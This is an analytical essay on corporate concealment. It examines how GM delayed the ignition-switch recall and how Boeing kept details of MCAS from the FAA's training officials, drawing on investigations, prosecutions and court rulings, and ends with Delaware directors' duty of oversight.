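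When the stalls began, GM had a committee that should have been able to connect them with the airbags. Valukas (2014), in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*, explains that the committee included engineers from different vehicle systems so that someone would notice if a fault in one part affected another. A presentation to this committee on March 1, 2005, listed two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch itself. GM closed the inquiry that month because none of the fixes was "an acceptable business case".

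One manager, responsible for the Cobalt's performance, disagreed. He thought suddenly losing power steering and brakes might be dangerous and that GM should fix the fault whatever it cost. His colleagues heard him and overruled him, so this was a bad decision more than a failure to escalate. But he had not thought of the airbags either, and his colleagues might have taken him more seriously if he had.

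A second inquiry began two months later. Engineers agreed to replace the slot in the key's head with a small hole, which would have kept the key ring from pulling so far to one side. The change would have cost less than a dollar a car, but they dropped it. GM finally made it for the 2010 model. An engineer joked at the time that the issue had been around "since man first lumbered out of [the] sea". Owners who complained before then could get a plastic insert that had the same effect, but only about 430 received one between 2005 and 2014.

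In April 2006 DeGiorgio approved a stronger switch. Delphi had drawn up the design five years earlier, according to Automotive News Europe's *Blame for switch from hell falls heavily on one GM engineer* (2014). GM practice required a new part number, but he kept the old one, so nobody could tell the two switches apart without opening them. Investigators later saw that airbags failed mainly in older Cobalts and could not understand why, since all Cobalts apparently had the same switch.

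Valukas told the Senate that DeGiorgio had concealed the change by keeping the same part number. Keeping it certainly hid the change, but it is less clear whether he intended that. He had a motive, because a new number might have led someone to ask what had been wrong with the switch he had approved. *DeGiorgio* (Auberno, 2014) reports that he told company investigators in 2009 and 2012 that he had not authorized a change. But GM documented the change internally, and a March 2007 note from another inquiry recorded that he had increased the torque. He told Valukas's team that he remembered none of it, and he has maintained that he did nothing wrong.

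People outside GM connected the switch with the airbags much sooner. In October 2006, two teenagers died in Wisconsin in a Cobalt whose airbags did not deploy. Four months later, a police officer who had examined the wreck reported that the ignition seemed to have been in Accessory, "preventing the airbags from deploying". Researchers at Indiana University suggested the same cause in April 2007 and cited GM's own bulletin to dealers about the switch. Starting from a single wreck probably helped these investigators, because the key's position and the unopened airbags were part of the same problem. At GM, separate groups of engineers had treated the stalls and the airbags as separate problems, which is close to what Vaughan calls structural secrecy. Under the doctrine of collective knowledge, GM could arguably have known of the danger by 2004, although no investigator there seems to have understood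 it.

The early evidence was also poor. The Ion's airbag module could not record anything once it had lost power, so its data did not explain the crashes. In November 2004 a passenger died in an Ion whose airbags had failed, and the driver pleaded guilty to negligent homicide.

This explanation works less well for the senior manager who ran GM's investigations group day-to-day. He had dealt with the stalls in 2005. In May 2007, after NHTSA asked about the number of airbag failures in Cobalts and Ions, his group entered that problem in the first stage of the recall process and then did nothing more about it. He knew about both the stalls and the airbag failures, though there is no evidence that he connected them.

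### The lawyers and the fish scales

GM's lawyers saw the crashes one lawsuit at a time. In early 2011 an engineer told them why the airbags had failed in a crash that killed a 25-year-old nursing student in Tennessee. The ignition switch had been in the Off position, so the airbag module had powered down. Outside lawyers warned that GM might have to pay punitive damages, and GM settled the case three months later.

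GM's lawyers settled claims but also raised concerns internally. The GM attorney who handled most of the airbag claims worried that investigators were neglecting the problem, and in July 2011 the legal department arranged a meeting with them, which was unusual. Before the meeting, the senior manager of investigations wrote to a colleague that the problem was "ugly". He assigned an investigator, who had made little progress by March 2012, when the attorney called a second meeting.

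Two weeks after that meeting, GM engineers went to a salvage yard to look for an electrical fault. One of them noticed how easily a Cobalt's key turned, so they sent a colleague to a bait and tackle shop for a scale used to weigh fish and measured the force needed to turn the key. An electrical engineer then found the customer complaints and the old bulletin to dealers. The next day, after ten years in which these facts had been scattered, he told his boss that the switch was a probable cause of the airbag failures. His boss told the senior manager and GM's safety lawyer the same day.

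The investigation then nearly stopped. The safety lawyer asked a vice president to act as "Executive Champion" and move the matter forward, but the vice president asked for more scientific study. On May 22, 2012, investigators using better equipment at another salvage yard confirmed that most of the 2003 to 2007 cars they tested were below GM's specification. Still, nobody took the problem to the weekly review where the recall process began.

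How far above this vice president the knowledge went is in dispute. NAFUSA reported that Valukas cleared Mary Barra and the general counsel, Michael Millikin. Barra had run global product development since 2011. At a hearing transcribed in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016), Representative Diana DeGette noted that at least one executive working on the switch had reported directly to Barra. DeGette accepted that Barra might not have known but thought this was "nothing to be proud of". The directors' ignorance later became an issue in a shareholder suit.

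### What Valukas found and what his critics wanted

GM asked Valukas in March 2014 to find out why the recall had taken so long. His team conducted more than 350 interviews with over 230 people and collected more than 41 million documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws*. He finished his report in under three months.

Valukas's best-known findings concern meetings. The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released* describes the "GM nod", in which everyone in the room agreed to a plan and then left and did nothing. In the "GM salute", people crossed their arms and pointed outward to indicate that someone else was responsible. The nod is a particularly deceptive failure of escalation because the person who raised the concern leaves believing that others will act on it.

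Valukas also described employees as reluctant to report problems up the chain of command or to put safety concerns in writing. He found no evidence of a deliberate cover-up, but the reluctance to write things down makes this less reassuring. Employees who avoided recording ordinary safety concerns would presumably have been even more careful not to record an agreement to hide one, so even 41 million documents might contain no trace of it. The interviews partly address this problem, although anyone involved in a cover-up would have had a strong reason to be vague in them.

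GM commissioned the inquiry from its own lawyers, which is the obvious objection to it. Valukas was chairman of Jenner & Block, GM's outside counsel, as Insurance Journal (2014) noted, and in September 2015 prosecutors addressed their agreement with GM to him as one of the company's attorneys. New Economic Perspectives' *How Institutional Defects Get Ignored* (2014) argued that conflicts of interest affect people's judgment without their noticing. It also accused him of missing extensive fraud in his earlier report on the bank Lehman Brothers. These objections are a reason to check his conclusions, but they don't identify any error in his findings about GM.

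More useful objections point to specific gaps. In a letter, the Center for Auto Safety called the report "what amounts to a corporate defense against criminal charges". The group complained that Valukas had interviewed nobody about the 2001 choice of a short-plunger switch over a safer long-plunger one, and that he had ignored 2,004 death and injury claims about the recalled cars that GM had reported to NHTSA. Many of those claims may have had nothing to do with the switch, but an investigator looking for early warnings would want to see them.

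WBOI (2014) reported that Valukas also had only limited records from Delphi and no access to its employees. These gaps matter most for the period before production, when DeGiorgio and Delphi were discussing the failed tests.

Representative Tim Murphy, who chaired the House hearing, noted that the report also did not establish whether GM's lawyers had knowingly withheld information from people suing the company, which he thought "should be the crux of a cover-up". In the lawsuit over the Georgia crash, for example, GM falsely denied having made any design change that affected the switch's torque, but its lawyers could have believed the denial if they relied on DeGiorgio. Senator Claire McCaskill, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2015), accused the legal department of fighting individual lawsuits while doing nothing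 about the defect behind them. Her accusation is too harsh on the lawyer who twice arranged meetings with the investigators, but it describes the results fairly.

Valukas replied that GM had given him unrestricted access and that his team had checked employees' statements against documents and other witnesses. He left it to government officials, and perhaps to judges and juries, to decide whether anyone was civilly or criminally culpable, which was the question his critics most wanted answered.

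Valukas's report had some outside support. Representative Fred Upton said that the House committee had reviewed over a million pages and interviewed key people at GM and NHTSA, and that its investigation "tracks with" the report. Federal prosecutors later praised GM's internal investigation as "swift and robust". Their chronology agrees with Valukas's on most events, partly because GM gave them the facts it had gathered.

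### What GM admitted in 2015

On September 17, 2015, prosecutors in New York announced two charges against GM and an agreement to defer prosecution for three years. If GM complied with the agreement, which included an independent monitor, the prosecutors would then ask a court to dismiss the charges.

The first charge was that GM had schemed to conceal the defect from NHTSA between the spring of 2012 and February 2014. The second was wire fraud, partly because GM had advertised the safety of used cars that contained the switch. GM had not told its dealers about the problem, and they sold about 800 of these cars with a certificate that covered the ignition system.

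The statement of facts is the clearest account of who took part in the delay. It describes the senior manager, the investigator under him, the safety director above them both, the safety lawyer, and the director who managed the recall process. It does not allege that the chief executive or the board of directors knew. Before telling NHTSA, the people it describes worked on finding an affordable repair that customers would like, getting enough parts, and fully explaining why only the older cars were affected.

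Meanwhile, GM described its recall process to NHTSA in flattering terms. At a meeting on November 7, 2013, it showed a slide of its average times for 2012. Problems had spent 33 days under investigation before entering the formal process, and GM had decided on a recall 13 days after that. The ignition switch had entered the process two days before the meeting, after about 804 days of investigation, and the decision took another 87 days. The averages may have been accurate, since they covered completed recalls, but they were still misleading because GM left out the switch, which was the most important case.

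Bloomberg's *GM to pay $900 million after probe* (2015) reported that no individual faced charges. The lack of charges is weak evidence about whether anyone behaved dishonestly, because Congress had set no criminal penalty for failing to report a safety defect and prosecutors had to prove that the conduct broke some other law. Preet Bharara, the U.S. attorney, told reporters that his office applied the laws "as we find them, not as we wish they might be", according to Courthouse News.

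### Do the two accounts conflict?

GM's admissions are compatible with its earlier statement that Valukas had found no cover-up, because prosecutors did not claim that the company's leaders directed the concealment. *Ethical Culture and Legal Liability*, a law review article by Jennings and Trautman, attributes the whole delay of more than ten years to an "elaborate cover-up". That is hard to reconcile with the years when GM's investigators did not know why the airbags were failing.

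Valukas and the prosecutors differ over what happened from the spring of 2012. Valukas describes an investigation without urgency, which DeGiorgio delayed further by denying that he had changed the switch. In Valukas's account, GM's staff understood the change only in 2013, after an expert for the family suing over the Georgia crash took two switches apart. Prosecutors treat the change as a detail that GM did not need. By late May 2012, GM's investigators knew which cars had weak switches and what a weak switch could do. An executive who oversaw the later meetings said they were held to choose a remedy and define the scope of the recall, not to find the cause.

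GM's actions after it had the missing explanation support the prosecutors. At a deposition on April 29, 2013, the family's lawyer showed DeGiorgio x-rays of the two switches, with plungers of different lengths. He denied knowing of any change, but the next day he took two switches apart and saw the difference. He says he told his boss and another supervisor, who advised him to leave the matter to the lawyers. GM could have started a recall that week. Instead it hired an expert, who confirmed the change in July, and waited for documents from Delphi, which arrived in October. During this delay, in June, a 23-year-old man died in Quebec when his 2007 Cobalt left the road and the driver's airbag failed.

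The conduct from 2012 meets all four conditions for deliberate suppression. Several people knew of the danger, the law entitled NHTSA to hear of it within days, and they kept the matter out of the process that would have led to a report. They also needed NHTSA not to know, because they planned to finish preparing before it could ask questions. This was suppression even though they always intended to tell NHTSA eventually.

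In the investigators' defense, GM's rules barred employees from reporting a defect to NHTSA until the three vice presidents had decided that one existed. But the investigators controlled whether the vice presidents considered the question. The same group had promptly taken the stalls to the first recall meeting in 2005, when it thought they were harmless, but did not do so in 2012, when it knew of deaths.

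The second defense came from the director of the recall process, who argued in December 2013 that announcing a defect before GM had the parts to fix it would frighten owners without helping them. But owners could have reduced the risk immediately by removing everything except the car key from their key rings. GM had recommended this in 2005, when it thought the problem was only an inconvenience.

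### An earlier omission

One decision in 2005 doesn't fit the simplest summary of the case, that GM failed to understand the danger until 2012 and then hid it. In February 2005, GM sent its dealers a notice that mentioned stalls. When GM replaced the notice with a formal bulletin, the senior manager of investigations had the word "stall" left out to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention. He knew that customers would use that word, and a dealer who searched for it would not find the bulletin.

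He left out a fact because he expected the regulator to object to it. That is deliberate withholding, even if he sincerely believed that stalls were harmless and the objection would be wrong. Nothing suggests that he knew of the link with the airbags, so he was not hiding that. GM's public assurance in June 2005 that the switch was not a safety issue may still have been honest, though the bulletin makes it harder to trust.

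The charges do not cover this omission, but that is weak evidence that prosecutors thought it innocent. The company they charged had bought the old General Motors' assets out of bankruptcy in July 2009, and it stated in the agreement that it did not accept responsibility for anything the old company had done. Prosecutors could show that the new company's staff knew by the spring of 2012 that the switch disabled airbags, but someone at GM may have kept something from NHTSA before then.

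GM's case still shows how silence or confusion can turn into suppression as the delay itself becomes something to hide, even if the change was less abrupt than the charges suggest. In 2007 GM would have had to explain a faulty switch. By the end of 2013 it also had to explain why it had known for so long without recalling the cars, and the safety director and the safety lawyer openly worried about how the "timeline" would look to NHTSA. The record does not establish that this worry slowed them down, and GM announced the recall within about two months. But the same worry would have been reasonable at any time after May 2012, and the reason for it grew with every month they waited.

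The senior manager's emails suggest that the change can be gradual for one person. In July 2011 he called the airbag failures ugly. In April 2012, weeks after hearing about the salvage yard, he wrote to colleagues that he had "not heard of" complaints about weak switches since 2005. Prosecutors called this inexplicable. He may have forgotten, or he may have been preparing an excuse. Either way, the reporting program that GM later created for worried employees would have helped little in 2012, because the people responsible for investigating such reports already knew.

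## Concealment from outsiders and the Boeing 737 MAX

GM's staff kept an entire defect from their regulator, while Boeing kept a dangerous change to the 737 MAX's flight-control software from only some officials at its regulator, the FAA. Boeing told the officials judging whether the plane was airworthy about the change, but let those deciding how much training its pilots needed go on believing an outdated description. The training decision was worth hundreds of millions of dollars to Boeing.

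### Software that could push the nose down

In 2011 Boeing needed a plane to compete with Airbus's more fuel-efficient A320 and believed it had no time to design a new one, so it put larger engines on its existing 737. The old engines hung only 17 inches above the ground, so the new ones had to go higher and farther forward. With the engines there, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, thrust pitched the nose up further when it was already high, which could lead to a stall, in which the wings lose lift. In a tight, high-speed turn that the FAA requires as a test, pilots also felt the control column slacken when its resistance should have changed smoothly.

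Boeing's solution was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). A sensor on the side of the plane measured the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. When the angle was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilots. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down even though the plane was flying normally, and it could do so again after the pilots corrected it. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times in about six minutes on the Ethiopian Airlines flight.

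Boeing first designed MCAS to act only in the test turn, at about 60% to 80% of the speed of sound. In March 2016 Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the 737 MAX program, and Michael Teal, its chief project engineer, approved a more powerful version for low speeds, which the plane needed to meet the FAA's requirements on stalls. MCAS could now act at speeds as low as about 20% of the speed of sound, according to the Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) with Boeing. That range includes takeoff and landing, when a plane has little height in which to recover. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if a sensor failed.

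### Why training mattered

The FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group decides what training pilots need to move from an older version of a plane to a new one. Boeing wanted the 737 MAX to require no more than "Level B" training, which pilots could finish on a tablet in a few hours. "Level D" training would have required sessions in a full-flight simulator, which cost an airline millions of dollars and take pilots off passenger flights.

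In 2011 Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest later had 200 planes on firm order and options on 191 more, so this promise alone could have cost Boeing between $200 million and $391 million.

Boeing treated Level B as settled long before the FAA decided. Teal called it a "design objective". In 2013 managers rejected a backup airspeed indicator, partly because it might have led to simulator training. Boeing announced in a July 2014 press release that pilots of the previous 737 would not need a simulator course. The FAA provisionally approved Level B two years later.

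### What Boeing withheld

Some of those who knew about the withheld information were *authorized representatives*, Boeing employees whom the FAA allows to check designs on its behalf. They are supposed to represent the FAA's interests, although Boeing pays them.

| What Boeing withheld | Who at Boeing knew | Who did not hear of it | Did a rule require disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 2012 simulator test with a response time above 10 seconds | Engineers, test pilots and at least four authorized representatives | The FAA, airlines and their pilots | No |
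| The existence of MCAS | The people who worked on it | Airline pilots | Only if the FAA's training report mentioned MCAS |
| MCAS's operation at low speed | Program leaders and engineers, and from November 2016 two technical pilots | The FAA's training officials, airlines and their pilots | Yes, informing the training officials was the technical pilots' job |
| A sensor alert that did not work | Staff who found the fault in August 2017, and an authorized representative | The FAA, airlines and their pilots | The alert had to work on every plane Boeing delivered |

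In the November 2012 test, Boeing examined what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. According to the House committee, a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. It described the test as a "slow reaction time scenario", so the pilot may have delayed on purpose. Either way, before Boeing made MCAS more powerful, it had learned that a slow response could destroy the plane.

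The committee accepted that Boeing had no legal duty to share the result but called its failure to do so "inconceivable and inexcusable". The officials certifying the plane clearly should have been told how it might crash, but it is much less clear that anyone meant to keep this from them. The committee's findings do not identify anyone who decided to hide the test, and Teal told the committee that he had not known of it when he approved the redesign. If that is true, the result also failed to reach him inside Boeing, which a plan to hide it from the FAA would not explain.

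The history behind the omission of MCAS from pilots' manuals goes back at least to June 2013, when Boeing employees at a meeting planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system called speed trim. According to the minutes, presenting it as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative agreed with the plan. The employees chose this description for its effect on the regulator, but they had not yet hidden the software. Boeing briefed the FAA's training officials on MCAS in June 2015, when the software still worked only at high speed.

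On March 30, 2016, hours after Leverkuhn and Teal approved the redesign, the chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the flight crews' operations manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. Despite the timing, the House committee could not establish that anyone had coordinated the two events, and Forkner's later messages suggest that he had not heard of the redesign either.

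### The chief technical pilot's messages

The Justice Department's 2021 agreement describes what followed, calling the chief technical pilot "Boeing Employee-1" and a colleague "Boeing Employee-2". On November 15, 2016, the chief technical pilot was flying a 737 MAX simulator when MCAS seemed to activate at low speed. He messaged his colleague that it was "running rampant" and that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that it wasn't a lie, because no one had told them. Until then, they had made an honest mistake, which Boeing caused by not telling its own technical pilots about the redesign.

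Prosecutors based the criminal charge on what the two men did next. A senior engineer confirmed that MCAS could act outside the test turn. When an FAA training official asked about the simulator session, the chief technical pilot did not mention the change. A week after the messages, Boeing returned the FAA's draft training report with his proposal to delete the references to MCAS. He said that MCAS operated outside normal flying conditions, which had been true of the original version but was now false. In January 2017 he reminded the FAA to make the deletion. The FAA published the report in July with Level B training, and neither the report nor the pilots' manuals mentioned MCAS.

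If this account is right, it meets all four conditions for deliberate suppression. The pilots knew of the change, the training officials were entitled to hear of it, and the chief technical pilot gave them an outdated reason for leaving MCAS out. According to the agreement, the two men did this to protect the Level B decision. Knowledge is the condition most open to dispute. In his message, the chief technical pilot said the explanation came from a simulator engineer and did not sound certain of it, and a pilot might reasonably blame odd behavior in a simulator on the simulator. The senior engineer's confirmation makes it harder to believe that he did so. Deccan Herald reported that Forkner's lawyers said he did not mislead regulators.

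### The alert that did not work

A separate alert was supposed to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, which can happen when one of them is faulty. In August 2017, three months after the plane entered service, Boeing reported to its software supplier that the alert worked only with an optional display, which more than 80% of the planes lacked. Boeing had approved this version of the software two years earlier without noticing the problem.

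An authorized representative agreed to postpone the repair until 2020, when Boeing planned to introduce another model. Staff wrote a notice to the airlines, but Boeing never sent it, and the supplier wrongly believed that the airlines knew. By the time of the Lion Air crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 planes with an alert that did not work. The FAA's acting head later told the House committee that safety regulations did not require the alert, but that it had to work on every plane once it was part of the approved design.

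The flight manual that Boeing gave Lion Air in August 2018 described the alert as if it worked. This is weaker evidence of suppression than such a specific false assurance would normally be, because manuals reuse standard text and whoever issued this one may not have known about the fault. The unsent notice is more troubling, because somebody at Boeing evidently thought the airlines should know, and either another employee decided that they should not or nobody followed through on sending it.

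### Whom the investigators blamed

The House committee's report described a "culture of concealment" at Boeing. The committee's Democratic staff produced the report after collecting an estimated 600,000 pages of records and conducting two dozen interviews. The phrase is broad enough to cover the simulator test, the missing information about MCAS, and the alert. But it groups lawful decisions to say nothing with fraud, and it doesn't identify who intended what. It also doesn't cover the engineering assumptions and weak supervision that the committee also blamed.

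The Justice Department reached a much narrower conclusion in 2021. It blamed two technical pilots and found that the misconduct was not pervasive, carried out by many employees, or "facilitated by senior management". Claims Journal's *Boeing Seen Getting Off Easy in Fraud Settlement on 737 Max* (2021) described the settlement as narrowly focused on the two pilots. Lawyers for families of the Ethiopian Airlines victims called the pilots' conduct "just the tip of the iceberg", according to The Chronicle.

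The department gave this finding as one of its reasons for not appointing an independent monitor, and the finding served Boeing's interests. In calculating the fine in the same agreement, prosecutors raised Boeing's culpability score because someone among its "substantial authority personnel" had taken part in the offense, condoned it or been willfully ignorant of it. The agreement does not identify this person. It could be someone senior to the chief technical pilot, but it could also be the pilot himself, because the term in the federal sentencing guidelines includes employees outside senior management who exercise substantial discretion.

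Four years later, the Justice Department's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) attributed the deception to Boeing "through its employees". Its list of reasons for the settlement does not repeat the sentence that cleared senior management. Prosecutors may have become less sure of that sentence, or they may no longer have needed it, since by then they were requiring Boeing to hire an independent compliance consultant.

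### The criminal case

In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States and agreed on the same day to defer the case for three years. Boeing accepted a statement of facts and agreed to pay $2.5 billion. About 70% of this was compensation to airlines, and Boeing could count what it had already paid them toward that share. Another $500 million went to the families of the dead. The criminal penalty of $243.6 million only took back what Boeing itself estimated it had saved by avoiding simulator training.

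Prosecutors also charged Forkner, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. The verdict is hard to reconcile with the 2021 agreement, in which Boeing accepted that the stated facts proved the conspiracy beyond a reasonable doubt. But Forkner had never agreed to those facts, and Boeing could end a damaging investigation by accepting an account that blamed only two employees below senior management. Its admission is therefore better evidence against Boeing than against him. The acquittal also does not show that the FAA's training officials knew about the redesign, which they learned of only after the Lion Air crash.

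The families had not known that prosecutors were negotiating with Boeing. In 2020 the Justice Department told a representative of the Ethiopian Airlines families that there was no criminal investigation, and it later apologized for doing so. Judge Reed O'Connor ruled in October 2022 that the relatives who had come to court were victims of Boeing's crime. A few months later he found that the department had violated their right to confer with prosecutors, but had done so because of a legal error rather than in bad faith.

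In May 2024 the department declared that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement. The breach concerned Boeing's factories rather than MCAS. Boeing had not done enough to prevent false or incomplete manufacturing records, and prosecutors wrote that senior executives had prioritized moving planes through the factory over reducing out-of-sequence work, which makes defects more likely. This is evidence of what executives valued between 2021 and 2023, but it is little evidence of what they knew in 2016.

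Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but the court rejected the deal on December 5, 2024, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, a history of the case. The deal would have required Boeing to spend at least $455 million on compliance and its directors to meet the families, as the department's outline of the terms shows. The May 2025 agreement kept both requirements but not the guilty plea. Boeing admitted that the conduct was a crime and agreed to pay another $243.6 million penalty and $444.5 million to the families. In return, the department promised to drop the charge.

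ch-aviation (2025) quoted the department's explanation that the agreement avoided "the uncertainty and litigation risk" of a trial. The department said that a jury might spare Boeing any further punishment, Fortune (2025) reported. Forkner's acquittal probably made this risk feel real. Prosecutors had accused Boeing of committing fraud through two particular employees, and if a second jury also doubted that those two meant to deceive anyone, the charge offered nobody else whose intent could convict the company. But Boeing had promised in 2021 not to dispute the statement of facts if the case went to trial, which makes the department's caution harder to understand.

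O'Connor dismissed the charge on November 6, 2025. He wrote that the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability" for the safety of air travelers but that he had no authority to reject the government's decision, Insurance Journal reported. On March 31, 2026, the Fifth Circuit rejected the families' appeals, holding that their challenge to the 2021 agreement was moot because that agreement no longer bound anyone, and that it had no jurisdiction to review whether the dismissal served the public interest. The same court had told them in 2023 that their challenge was premature, as their lawyer complained in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026). In May the court refused to rehear the case (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026).

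The statement of facts has therefore not been tested in a trial of Boeing. The 2025 agreement does not protect individuals from prosecution, and the department can revive the charge against Boeing if the company breaks the agreement.

### Did the leaders direct it?

The evidence for a cover-up led from the top comes mainly from the House report. Boeing's leaders made Level B a goal of the program and promised it to customers. In February 2015 the chief technical pilot warned Leverkuhn, Teal and others by email that simulator training would be "unrecoverable" for some airlines. A year later, Leverkuhn and Teal approved the redesign that put Level B at risk. In a letter after the Lion Air crash, the office of a Boeing vice president defended removing MCAS from training material and asked for even less training on MCAS than Level B, so that pilots would only have to read about it.

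This shows what the leaders wanted and why, but not that any of them knew the FAA's training officials were relying on an outdated description of MCAS. Teal said that when he approved the redesign, he did not know that MCAS depended on a single sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. He had an interest in saying so, but the claim is somewhat more believable because it is embarrassing for a chief project engineer to admit. He had no direct authority over the engineers who advised him.

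Boeing told the FAA's airworthiness officials about the redesign, which also counts against a plan by the leadership to hide it from the training officials, because any of those told might have mentioned it to a colleague who dealt with training. An executive could have accepted that risk, since only the training officials could require a simulator, but the risk would have been large. The Justice Department's 2021 finding is further evidence against such a plan, though it came out of a negotiation with Boeing. A cover-up directed by the program's leaders remains possible, but the record does not establish it. What Boeing's directors knew and asked is a separate question.

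### A danger that nobody saw whole

Other parts of the House report support a less sinister explanation, which is that Boeing employees misjudged the danger. In 2015 an authorized representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in June 2016, an authorized representative raised concerns about faulty sensor readings, and Boeing's test pilots discounted them. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague replied that he did not think so, except that a pilot who kept fighting MCAS could end up with the plane badly out of trim, which is roughly what happened in both crashes.

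The concerns these people raised did not lead to adequate changes in the design. The engineers who understood the redesign did not tell the technical pilots about it, and the chief project engineer did not know what the simulator test had found. These are examples of structural secrecy, which also existed at the FAA. Under the doctrine of collective knowledge, the FAA arguably knew about the redesign before it certified the plane, because its airworthiness staff did. But training officials worked in a separate group with its own reporting lines, and the House committee found that the agency's offices communicated poorly with each other.

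Some of those who knew about the simulator test or the alert may also have stayed silent because they were afraid. In a 2016 survey, 39% of the Boeing authorized representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Others who knew may have seen no need to tell the FAA, since the rules did not require them to report everything they knew.

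Misjudgment also explains more of the second crash than concealment does. By December 2018 the FAA knew about MCAS, and it knew from Boeing that the company had not reassessed sensor failures after the redesign. The FAA estimated that without a fix the 737 MAX could have 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the Ethiopian Airlines crash happened three months later.

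If the Justice Department's account is accurate, misjudgment cannot explain the proposals to delete MCAS from the training report after the messages of November 2016. Nor can it explain what Employee-2, by then chief technical pilot, reportedly did after the Lion Air crash, when the earlier omission had become another thing to hide, as at GM. He told an FAA official that he had not known about MCAS's wider range. He also caused Boeing to give a presentation in which it said that the FAA had agreed to remove MCAS from the report, without mentioning that the FAA had lacked the relevant facts.

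### Suppression without an order

Leaders can cause suppression without ordering it or even knowing about it. Suppose the head of the battery company promises a manager a large bonus for launching in June and lets him write the safety summary for the regulator. In May the manager learns about the three hot packs. He doesn't need to be told to leave them out, because he already knows what his boss wants. He also has a reason not to ask, since his boss might put reporting them ahead of the launch.

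The statement of facts in the 2021 agreement fits this pattern closely. Boeing made the technical pilots responsible for telling the FAA everything relevant to training but also expected them to secure Level B. In December 2014 the chief technical pilot wrote that if Boeing lost Level B, the blame for costing the company tens of millions of dollars would fall "squarely on my shoulders". When the FAA provisionally approved Level B in August 2016, he told colleagues that the program's managers were "VERY happy". The next month, according to the House committee, Boeing gave its technical pilots an award for helping develop the training.

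Almost every employee has targets and most do not deceive regulators, so attributing concealment to a target requires evidence that the person connected the target with the decision to withhold something. The evidence here is an email the chief technical pilot wrote on November 10, 2016, five days before the simulator session, about a possible change to another part of the flight controls. He wrote that the program had directed his team not to create any differences from the older 737, and that telling the FAA there was one after all would be "a huge threat" to the Level B decision. The email was not about MCAS, so it does not prove what he did later, but it shows how he thought about telling the FAA of such a difference.

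If this is what happened, the leaders did not suppress the information themselves, and they were willfully blind only if they strongly suspected the deception and avoided confirming it. They were still responsible for letting the people who needed a particular answer from the regulator control what the regulator was told. Boeing later moved the technical pilots into the same organization as its flight-test team and had them report through the chief engineer instead of the business units, which suggests that it also saw a problem with the arrangement.

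The two pilots' actions do not explain all of the concealment, however. The plan to play down MCAS dates from 2013, before either of them led the team. Engineers and authorized representatives knew about the 10-second test, and the decision to postpone repairing the alert did not depend on simulator training. The Justice Department's account may be correct about the crime charged but omit most of what Boeing failed to tell outsiders.

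## When a board was kept in the dark and when it did not ask

Boeing's technical pilots were responsible for telling the FAA about changes to the 737 MAX, but shareholders who sued after the crashes alleged that nobody was responsible for telling the company's directors whether the plane was safe. That is a different accusation from saying that executives hid the danger, although "the board was not told" could describe either.

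### What directors can know

A board of directors oversees a company without running it. Directors usually have other work, and even a busy board may meet only every month or two. Nearly everything they read about the company comes from the executives they supervise. They can ask for more, question the safety staff without the chief executive in the room, or hire an outside expert, but they need some reason to.

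Suppose the directors of the battery company never hear about the three hot packs. There are three likely explanations:

| Why the directors did not hear | What happened at the battery company | Where to look for evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An executive hid it | The chief executive cut the packs from the board's report because the directors might delay the launch | Earlier drafts of the report, and his answers to directors' questions |
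| No rule sent it to them | Staff report recalls and big lawsuits to the board, but test failures go no higher than the review committee | Written reporting rules and their thresholds |
| They never asked | Fire safety has not been on the board's agenda in five years | Minutes and committee charters |

These explanations can overlap. If a board never asks about fires, a chief executive who wants to hide them does not have to lie, so he leaves much less evidence of his intent than he would by answering a question falsely.

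It can also be unclear when a board knows something. Valukas found that GM's directors first heard about the ignition switch in February 2014. But one director probably knew earlier, because Mary Barra had learned of it in December and joined the board on January 15, according to *In re General Motors Company Derivative Litigation* (Glasscock, 2015), the ruling in a shareholder suit against the directors.

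### The duty of oversight

GM and Boeing are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law governs what their directors must do to stay informed. In 1996, in a case about the health-care company Caremark, Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure their company has a reasonable information and reporting system. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this *duty of oversight* ten years later in *Stone v. Ritter*.

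Directors can breach the duty in two ways. They can have "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls", or they can have set up a system and then consciously failed to monitor it, for instance by ignoring its warnings, which lawyers call red flags. Either way, it is a breach only if they knew they were not doing their job.

That last requirement makes the duty hard to enforce. Delaware lets a company exempt its directors from paying damages for carelessness, and GM had done so. Shareholders then have to prove disloyalty, which includes bad faith. Directors who make an honest but poor attempt at oversight are not acting in bad faith, even if the attempt is grossly negligent. Judges also worry that assessing the quality of the attempt would mean judging business decisions in hindsight.

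Bad faith of this kind resembles wilful blindness, but directors can breach the duty of oversight without suspecting any particular danger if they know they have made no real effort to learn of dangers.

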